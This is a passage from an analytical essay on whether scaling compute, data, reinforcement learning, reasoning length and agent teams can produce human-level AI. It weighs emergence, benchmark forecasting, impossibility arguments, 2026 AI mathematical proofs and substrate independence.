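The cause was a change in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to select which earlier tokens to draw on. Before the leap, the relevant parts of the network spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some concentrated it on the preceding token and others on the token to copy. When the team transplanted the attention patterns of 16 such parts into the version saved just before the leap, that version gained most of the ability.

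A difference due to chance can therefore look like a threshold in model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on many small models trained to add. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data, yet at many sizes they split into two groups, one that could handle longer numbers than those in training and one that could not. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group, but comparing an unlucky small model with a lucky larger one will make the improvement look like a breakthrough. A frontier lab that trains its largest model only once sees just one of the possible outcomes.

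Both sides of this debate agree that larger models are more capable. They disagree about whether the improvement is gradual. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use "emergence" both for sudden jumps and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. The strong version of the scaling hypothesis requires general abilities to keep appearing, but they could appear gradually. Gradual improvement would help anyone planning around the hypothesis, because it is easier to forecast.

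### Predicting test scores

Forecasters usually predict a larger model's test score in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict its loss, then convert that loss into a score with a curve fitted to smaller models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual conversion assumes the average loss contains all the information needed to predict the score, and that scores follow an S-shaped curve from the level of random guessing up to a ceiling.

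In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found scores to be predictable. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring the loss mattered too. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on one collection of web pages seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the team measured the loss on computer code. A test of common sense gave erratic results in one research group's experiments and a clean trend in another's. The groups used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. On a third test, one set of models showed no visible trend because their losses were too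 similar. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers run the experiments, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may remove it.

A group at Apple reached a more hopeful conclusion by skipping the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

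−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. If ten times the compute halves the right-hand side, for instance, a score of 50% will rise to 71% with ten times the compute and 84% with a hundred times. The team fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on a set of school maths problems.

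That is accurate enough to be useful, but a factor of 6.7 is a short extrapolation. The team also excluded results less than 5 points above random guessing from the fit because they were noisy. The law therefore describes how an ability improves once a model visibly has it, but can't be used to predict when a model will gain an ability it lacks.

The two studies are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in much the same way, while Lourie and colleagues compared experiments with different setups. Other results fit this reading. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on one curve relating loss to performance. But the accuracy figure was an average over five tests, and an average can hide a test that departs from the trend. For tests too hard for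 the models, the researchers measured the model's loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical pretraining losses differed substantially on tasks.

Models trained the same way usually score better on average when their loss is lower. In the Apple experiments, scores on maths problems rose along with the others, which partly answers the worry that a model could keep lowering its loss by memorising facts without learning to reason. The answer is only partial because a tenth of the training text in those experiments came from a dataset of mathematical reasoning.

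### Could any result refute the strong version?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the strong version of the scaling hypothesis makes new abilities unpredictable and so can't be refuted. They also argue that nobody knows how to measure machine intelligence. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists some reason to think the tests measure the same thing. Language models' results don't show this pattern, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the IQ scores that journalists reported for GPT-4 and Claude 3 effectively meaningless. They do not conclude that the models lack intelligence, because a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

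Even if a proponent drops unpredictability from the hypothesis, no failure can refute the claim that some amount of scale is enough, because the next size up might succeed, and one success would prove it. To make the claim refutable, a proponent has to name a training method, an amount of compute, a test and a minimum score before anyone trains the model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions in advance and use several kinds of score, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards.

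Before it finished training GPT-4, which it released in 2023, OpenAI predicted the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The prediction was accurate, but it covered an ability that the smaller models already had, and larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

Predictions about general ability have been much less precise. Branwen did give an amount of compute, 2.2 million times GPT-3's, but it was for matching people at predicting text, and nobody can yet afford to test it. Wei and colleagues called the BIG-Bench tasks that even the largest models failed "prime candidates" for future emergence, but did not say how large a model would have to be to pass them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which introduced a set of very hard academic questions, said in early 2025 that models could plausibly score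 above 50% by the end of that year. This was slightly too optimistic, since the best score in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, from February 2026, was 48.4%. But the forecast gave no amount of compute, so its failure is only weak evidence against the scaling hypothesis. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, made a bolder prediction in a 2026 interview reported by R&D World. He said that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That prediction could clearly fail, although he did not say how much scale it would take.

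Sceptics' predictions are often just as hard to score. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. Many users thought it was when it came out, but "underwhelming" has no agreed threshold.

The most famous milestone that people named in advance was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. AI proved the conjecture in November 2026. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the mathematical result people had most often named as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Just a week before the proof, according to Yudkowsky, forecasters had expected it in 2035. The proof is strong evidence that AI's abilities are growing, but it doesn't confirm a prediction of the scaling hypothesis, because nobody had said how much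 compute it would take.

So the strong version's predictions have held up in tests of particular skills over limited ranges of compute. Its proponents have not yet made a prediction about general ability up to human level that is precise enough to be proven wrong.

### Objections that no amount of scale is enough

Many researchers doubt that scale will be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

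The wording makes this hard to interpret. Someone who thinks AI needs one more good idea would give the same answer as someone who thinks machines can never match people. "Current approaches" could mean pretraining alone, or also the reinforcement learning that labs were then beginning to scale up. The respondents also answered before the results of 2026.

The most sweeping objection comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which offers a formal proof that learning human-like cognition from examples is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast for any computer to keep up. The paper concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

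The proof concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can sample examples of situations and of how people might behave in them, and must find a program, within a length limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than random guessing would. The required advantage over guessing may shrink as the description of a situation gets longer, but no faster than 1/n^d, where n is the length of the description and d is a constant.

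The argument then runs as follows:

1. Another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, asks whether some short program predicts a set of data perfectly or whether no short program does much better than tossing a coin.
2. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
3. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
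4. Therefore, if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, neither does AI-by-Learning.

"Fast" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The proof assumes that no fast algorithm solves NP-hard problems, even if it can make random choices. This assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P does not equal NP, and most computer scientists believe both.

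In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, takes exponential time. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a faster method. But a subexponential method can still be far too slow to count as fast. For example, 2^√n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. P versus NP remains open, so the refutation does not affect the proof by van Rooij and colleagues.

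*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) argues that the theorem's proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how the situations and behaviours are distributed. The theorem shows that no fast method works for every possible distribution, including ones designed to be as hard as possible to learn. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and the proof doesn't show that it is among the hard ones. A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek on a talk by van Rooij includes the qualification that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

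The same reasoning would show that learning to recognise cats from photographs is intractable, because one could replace the human behaviour in the problem with labels on pictures. Networks learn to recognise cats anyway, since real photographs have regularities that the hardest cases lack. To rule out human-level AI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour lacks regularities that a network can use. The steady fall in loss on human writing suggests that human behaviour has many of them.

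Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a different argument for impossibility. They hold that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that no achievable model can act intelligently in open-ended surroundings where the past is a poor guide. This seems to ask too much of a machine, since people cope with such surroundings without an exact model of them and a machine may not need one either. Landgrebe and Smith also attribute rising test scores partly to flawed tests and questions that leaked into the training data. That is a fair complaint about many benchmarks, but it can't explain a proof that did not exist when the model was trained.

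**World models.** Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up language models alone will not produce human-level AI. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which lets it predict the consequences of its actions and plan before it acts. He would train it on sights and sounds as well as words. A language model has to predict each token, but his JEPA design predicts a compressed summary of what comes next and ignores unimportant detail. Meta built a version called V-JEPA 2, and a robot running it followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

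The best reply is that predicting text may already produce a world model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an experiment in which a network trained to predict Othello moves formed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose its moves. But Othello is a tiny, fully specified world, and the result doesn't show that text alone can teach a model how a kitchen works.

LeCun's objection is also compatible with much of the scaling hypothesis, which is about general learning systems of any kind. If he is right, labs that scale up only language models are scaling the wrong thing, but his own design, JEPA, is also a neural network that learns from large amounts of data, and it may well improve with size. The labs have also hedged against this possibility. In early 2025, for example, Google DeepMind announced plans for very large models that simulate the world.

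**Learning from few examples.** A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner drove about 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 100,000 times as far on real roads alone. This comparison overstates the learner's advantage, because the learner had already spent years seeing roads, judging distances and moving around, with a brain shaped by evolution. But that seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

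Inefficient learning makes training more expensive, but doesn't by itself limit what a system can eventually learn. How much it matters depends on where the examples come from. In driving, programming and mathematics, engineers can simulate situations or set problems by the million, so more compute gives the system more practice. Nobody can generate millions of examples of running a company for ten years, or of handling a kind of crisis that has happened twice. If human-level AI has to do such work, it will need either to learn from far fewer examples or to apply what it learned elsewhere. Amodei is betting that broad enough training will let models apply what they learned elsewhere.

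Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail on cases unlike those they trained on. In a talk covered by R&D World, he gave examples such as image generators that draw five hands when someone asks for three. He regards scaling laws as observed trends that can end, as Moore's law did, and wants systems that combine specialised parts.

The Riemann proof is the strongest evidence against him. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two independent groups confirmed it the day after its release. No training data contained the proof, because nobody had found one. The mathematician Jonathan Keating had seen many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October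 proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but on a first look the new proof seemed completely different to him.

Alpöge also contributed. By his own account, he had the two of them working on a combination of ideas from a much simpler setting and guided them to the right version of the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check the answers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could prove famous theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test. That would still exclude many jobs where nobody can tell for years whether a decision was right.

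So a model can go well beyond its training data, at least where it can check its work. Marcus's remaining point is that models still fail at things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published four days after the Riemann proof, tests this with 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

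The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row if the tries are independent. But a person who can count mugs once can normally count them every time, and an employer who wants to hand a job to a machine needs the same consistency from it.

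These results fit Marcus's description of the models better than his explanation of it. Each of 12 models could solve at least 98% of the groups if it got several chances, but their scores for solving them consistently ranged from 19% to 92%. The weaker models could usually solve the problems but not reliably, and the best had closed most of that gap while remaining the kind of system Marcus criticises. The remaining failures are mostly in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. LeCun would expect a system built around language to be weakest there.

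## How much of the progress comes from scale

Today's best models differ from GPT-3 in much more than size. Since 2020, "scaling" has meant, in turn, more parameters, more text, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more agents. Labs pay for these in different ways and judge them by different measures, so a good return on one is weak evidence of a good return on another.

| What labs increase | Where the extra compute goes | What improves | How researchers measure the return |
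|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Training and every use | Prediction of new text | Loss |
| Training text | Training | Prediction of new text | Loss |
| Reinforcement learning | Training | Success at tasks with a clear score | Share of problems solved |
| Length of reasoning | Every use | Success at problems with many steps | Share solved for a given number of tokens |
| Number of agents | Every use | Speed, and perhaps the hardest problem within reach | Time taken, or score within a time limit |

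The pretraining laws apply to the first two rows. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times the training compute of the model before, raising it from about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 to 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The next two rows apply from 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning buy

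OpenAI announced o1 with two graphs of its score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. One plotted the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for inference. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but the axes were logarithmic and each covered about a hundredfold range. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the graphs in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) to compare the two kinds of scaling.

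Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is about half the first, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in inference. His figure is rounded, and extending the reinforcement learning trend to a 60-point gain gives about 4,300-fold. For o3, the next model, a similar graph shows the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, or about 7,400-fold for 60 points.

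By the same rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning should improve performance about as much as using three times as many reasoning tokens. Ord puts o3's reinforcement learning at about ten times o1's, and OpenAI's charts show o1 needing about three times as many tokens to match o3. The charts show the same gap between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of programming and graduate-level science. This would fit another tenfold increase, but OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so the second comparison is much weaker support than the first.

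Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that it takes about 1,000 times the inference compute to match the effect of 100 times the training compute, which is roughly the increase from one numbered GPT to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, matching that effect would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. He calls this "breathtakingly inefficient", and thinks the cause is how little the model learns from each attempt. A model gets a correction on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and be told only whether the result was right or wrong.

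Labs could nevertheless get gains from reinforcement learning with little extra compute at first, because they had been using so little for it. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
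| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the middle row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 would be the last cheap one. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which a lab pays for every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. Most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from chains of thought about 30 times longer.

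Ord had to read his slopes off a company's publicity charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did the experiments in the open, using more than 400,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips. Ericsson (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which discusses their paper of the same name, describes the field before it as a heap of small algorithmic tweaks, tested at tiny scales and often contradicting one another. The Meta team instead fitted a curve to each method:

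R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solved before. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 1, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% scores 24% at a tenth of M, 40% at M, 56% at ten times M and just under 60% at a hundred times M. On a logarithmic axis the middle of this curve looks like a straight line, which is probably the part OpenAI's graphs showed.

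For a model with 8 billion parameters, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted the score at 100,000 hours. Many popular tweaks changed only how quickly a model approached its maximum score. Other choices changed the maximum itself, as did using a larger model or letting it reason for longer.

The ceiling A depends on the method and the model, unlike the Chinchilla floor in pretraining, which is the randomness of text and which no system could remove. This difference matters for the size premise because a lab that keeps adding compute to the same recipe will stop gaining while most of the hard problems remain unsolved, and will have to change something else. However, the ceiling applies to one model's score on one set of problems, not to intelligence in general.

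Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses these experiments to reply to Ord. On comparable tests, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the Meta team's best recipe as with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient for o1 and o3 while it was a tiny part of the total cost, so Ord may have measured an early, inefficient version of it. However, the Meta runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, so they show that the slope can change but not what it is at a frontier lab.

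Epoch AI also disputes how long inference stays expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, across tasks, a given ability becomes five to ten times cheaper each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

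That helps anyone who can wait, but it helps less with the most advanced abilities at any given time, which a lab racing towards human-level AI has to pay for. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer outputs useful, but adds that the training also lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of reasoning.

Ord concluded by worrying that labs might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The mathematical results that AI models produced in 2026 make that look too pessimistic. We can't tell which step of his argument failed, because the labs haven't said how much reinforcement learning they used to train those models. They may have found a way to get more improvement from additional reinforcement learning, improved pretraining, or spent more on inference.

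### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

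OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave several versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which could run code, consult a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars.

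Other things changed besides the number of agents. OpenAI was using a new model, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. Nearly 100 agents had meanwhile solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, so staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Staff also shared the most useful ideas from each group with the rest. Nobody ran the same model on the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents to see what the extra ones contributed.

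Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, thinks using many agents contributed little. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that he told Patel in September, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He credited the model and said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam makes this a general argument. He says adding agents helps a group finish sooner but does much less to extend the range of problems it can solve. As with loss, the input needed for progress depends on the exponent. Doubling the output takes four times the input if the exponent is 0.5, but 1,024 times if it is 0.1. Logarithmic returns are worse still, and Naam finds that the clearest results for larger teams of agents are logarithmic or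 worse when measured by the difficulty of the problems they solve.

In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten, according to Understanding AI. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Economists describe the gain in speed with a number called λ, where *n* workers do the job *n*^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, they never get in one another's way. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for teams of people. At those values, 10,000 agents would work between 100 and 630 times as fast as one. If the same held for the model that solved Navier–Stokes, a single agent would have needed between one and six years, assuming it could do the job at all. It would also have used far fewer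 tokens, because 10,000 agents do 10,000 times as much computing in a given time but work only a few hundred times as fast.

Some studies of how AI might speed up its own development assume much better returns to research labour. In one model that Naam criticises, doubling that labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast under Ord's range.

A September study by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, counts against Naam's view. It found that teams of agents beat single agents on some tests even when the single agent had plenty of time, and that a team completed one task the single agent never finished. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so a team may be able to do a long job that one agent can't by splitting it up. But the study covered only a few examples, and teams helped most on long tasks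 where they could check their progress along the way, which describes mathematical proofs but not many other jobs.

The line between speed and ability is also not very firm. No lab would have waited six years for one agent to finish a proof, least of all with a model that would be obsolete within months. For practical purposes, the 10,000 agents made the result possible, even if Brown is right that the result is due almost entirely to the model.

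### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by the progress made at a fixed amount of compute. At the start of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these equal a twelvefold annual increase in compute. Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which attributes a little over half of the progress to compute and the rest to algorithms.

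That division assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed the main inventions one at a time from small models and found that these inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They thought the inventions they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten. Most of the remaining progress appeared only at large scale. Switching from LSTMs, the leading language networks of the 2010s, to transformers made the loss fall more steeply as compute grew, so the switch saved proportionally more compute for larger models.

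A good part of the progress came from combining more compute with better algorithms. Most of the later inventions would have helped a lab little on a 2012 budget, and a lab that spent a 2023 budget on an LSTM would have wasted much of it. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better designs lowered the error curve without changing its slope, but the transformer did change the slope.

The contribution of better data is even harder to measure, because data changes what a model is good at as well as how fast its loss falls. A lab that replaces forum posts with worked proofs will get a model that is better at mathematics for the same compute, but its loss on forum posts may well rise. An estimate based on ordinary text would miss the gain, and one based on mathematics tests would probably attribute it to better algorithms.

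In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon, which was a year older and had 180 billion parameters. Cohere's Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion.

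These cases are striking, but parameter count is a poor measure of scale. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama was 22 times smaller than Falcon but used only about five times less compute. It used slightly more compute than Chinchilla. Getting a better model within a year with a fifth of the compute is still impressive, and roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain per year, plus some luck or skill.

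Small models also depend on large ones. Epoch AI points out that once a frontier model can produce good chains of reasoning, a lab can train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate them. It adds that such small models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so test scores may exaggerate how far they have caught up. Hooker's examples are good evidence against judging a model by its size. But they don't show that a lab would do better to stop scaling, because the methods that improved the small models can improve large ones too, and the transformer improved large ones more.

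Labs now also use AI to find better methods, which makes it even harder to tell how much progress comes from scale. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress at the same pace. Much of a lab's progress could then come from AI even if that progress didn't speed up. Naam notes that Anthropic has described more powerful AI as key to maintaining its current pace.

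Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this figure because METR used unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of ability.

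Even if METR is right, part of the progress still comes from scale, because the AI doing the research was produced by large training runs and uses a great deal of compute while it works. More of that work also yields less than one might hope. Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

### Confirmed or stretched?

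In 2020 the strong scaling hypothesis was a fairly definite bet on larger networks and more data. If the bet was on pretraining alone, the labs no longer act as if it were true. They added reinforcement learning, then long reasoning, then cooperation between agents, and called each one scaling. If any improvement that uses more computers counts as scaling, few results could contradict the hypothesis.

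Defenders of the scaling hypothesis had said some of this beforehand, though. In 2019 Sutton named search and learning as the methods that make use of more computation, and a model that tries several lines of reasoning is doing something close to search. In his 2017 list, Amodei included an objective that keeps working as everything grows, without requiring that it be next-word prediction. They expected general methods to keep turning compute into ability, and so far that has happened.

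This broader claim would be in doubt if every known route levelled off despite competent work, if systems with hand-built knowledge of each subject overtook the general ones, or if a lab with a small fraction of its rivals' compute took the lead and kept it. None of these has happened. But we can't tell from the claim when one route will level off or whether another will be ready. Each new route has needed ideas as well as hardware. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Brown called working with other agents "a very difficult thing to train", and he has not fully explained how OpenAI managed it.

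So the shifts support the bitter lesson better than they support the strong version of the scaling hypothesis. They show that compute is very useful to anyone with a general method that can use it, but that the results of 2026 required new inventions as well as the method of 2020.

Some of the people most associated with scaling now talk more about invention. Sutskever expected the "age of research" to still need big computers, but he doubted that more of the same recipe would transform AI, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. Models have changed a great deal in the year since, but the recipe has changed too, so their progress doesn't show whether he was right.

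Altman said in 2026 that he would bet there is "another new architecture to find", as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as a retreat, since Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the words Marcus quotes are weaker than his headline. Altman says that a better architecture probably exists and that he would look for it, and he could also think that the present one would reach AGI more slowly. In his example, progress depended on both invention and scale. Nobody would have got the transformer by building larger LSTMs, but its advantage over them grew with compute, so the labs that gained most from it were the ones already prepared to scale.

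## Can intelligence run on any material?

Labs run their models on silicon chips, but only living brains are known to have the full range of human abilities. The scaling argument therefore needs its second premise, substrate independence, to rule out the possibility that the material limits which abilities a system can have. Philosophers have debated closely related claims since the 1960s, though usually about pain or consciousness.

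### Four claims that sound alike

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for what is now called multiple realizability, the claim that creatures with different physical make-ups can share the same kind of mental state. His opponents held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam pointed out that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If pain were a brain state, every creature that could possibly feel it would have to be in the same physical-chemical state when in pain, and Putnam thought it almost certain that they are not.

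Functionalism, a theory of what these creatures have in common, defines a mental state by its causes and effects, much as people define a mousetrap as a device that catches mice. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to distress, crying out and attempts to get relief. Computational functionalism adds that the causes and effects that matter are steps in a computation, so any system that runs the right program has a mind. A functionalist can reject this addition, because some functions, such as digestion, can't be carried out by computation alone.

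Two further claims are that a system running on chips can be intelligent and that it can be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes between the two. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, such as achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and consciousness by whether being that system feels like something.

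The scaling argument depends only on the claim about intelligence. Human-level AI is defined by the work it can do, so a machine could qualify even if it felt nothing, shared no mental state with any person and solved problems in ways no brain does. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be possible in every material, since labs only need it to be possible in chips. Seth prefers the term "substrate flexibility" because some materials probably can't support intelligence.

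### What a universal computer can do

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols by following a finite set of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if it has enough storage. Most computer scientists accept that these machines can carry out every algorithm, or step-by-step procedure. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory. So if the brain produces intelligent behaviour by an algorithm, or by something that an algorithm can approximate closely enough, a computer with enough memory can produce the same behaviour.

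Some problems can't be solved by any algorithm. For example, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Seth adds that computers can only approximate processes that involve continuous quantities, randomness or chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny rounding error grows until the simulation no longer follows the original. This would prevent a simulation from predicting what a particular mathematician will think next week. But it matters much less for intelligence, because a simulated mathematician who had different ideas could be just as good at mathematics.

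Speed is a bigger worry, since Turing's result puts no limit on how long the universal machine may take. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a brain could be possible in theory but too slow on any computer people could build. Turing's result therefore helps the scaling argument only if a machine can be intelligent without simulating a brain in that much detail.

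### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

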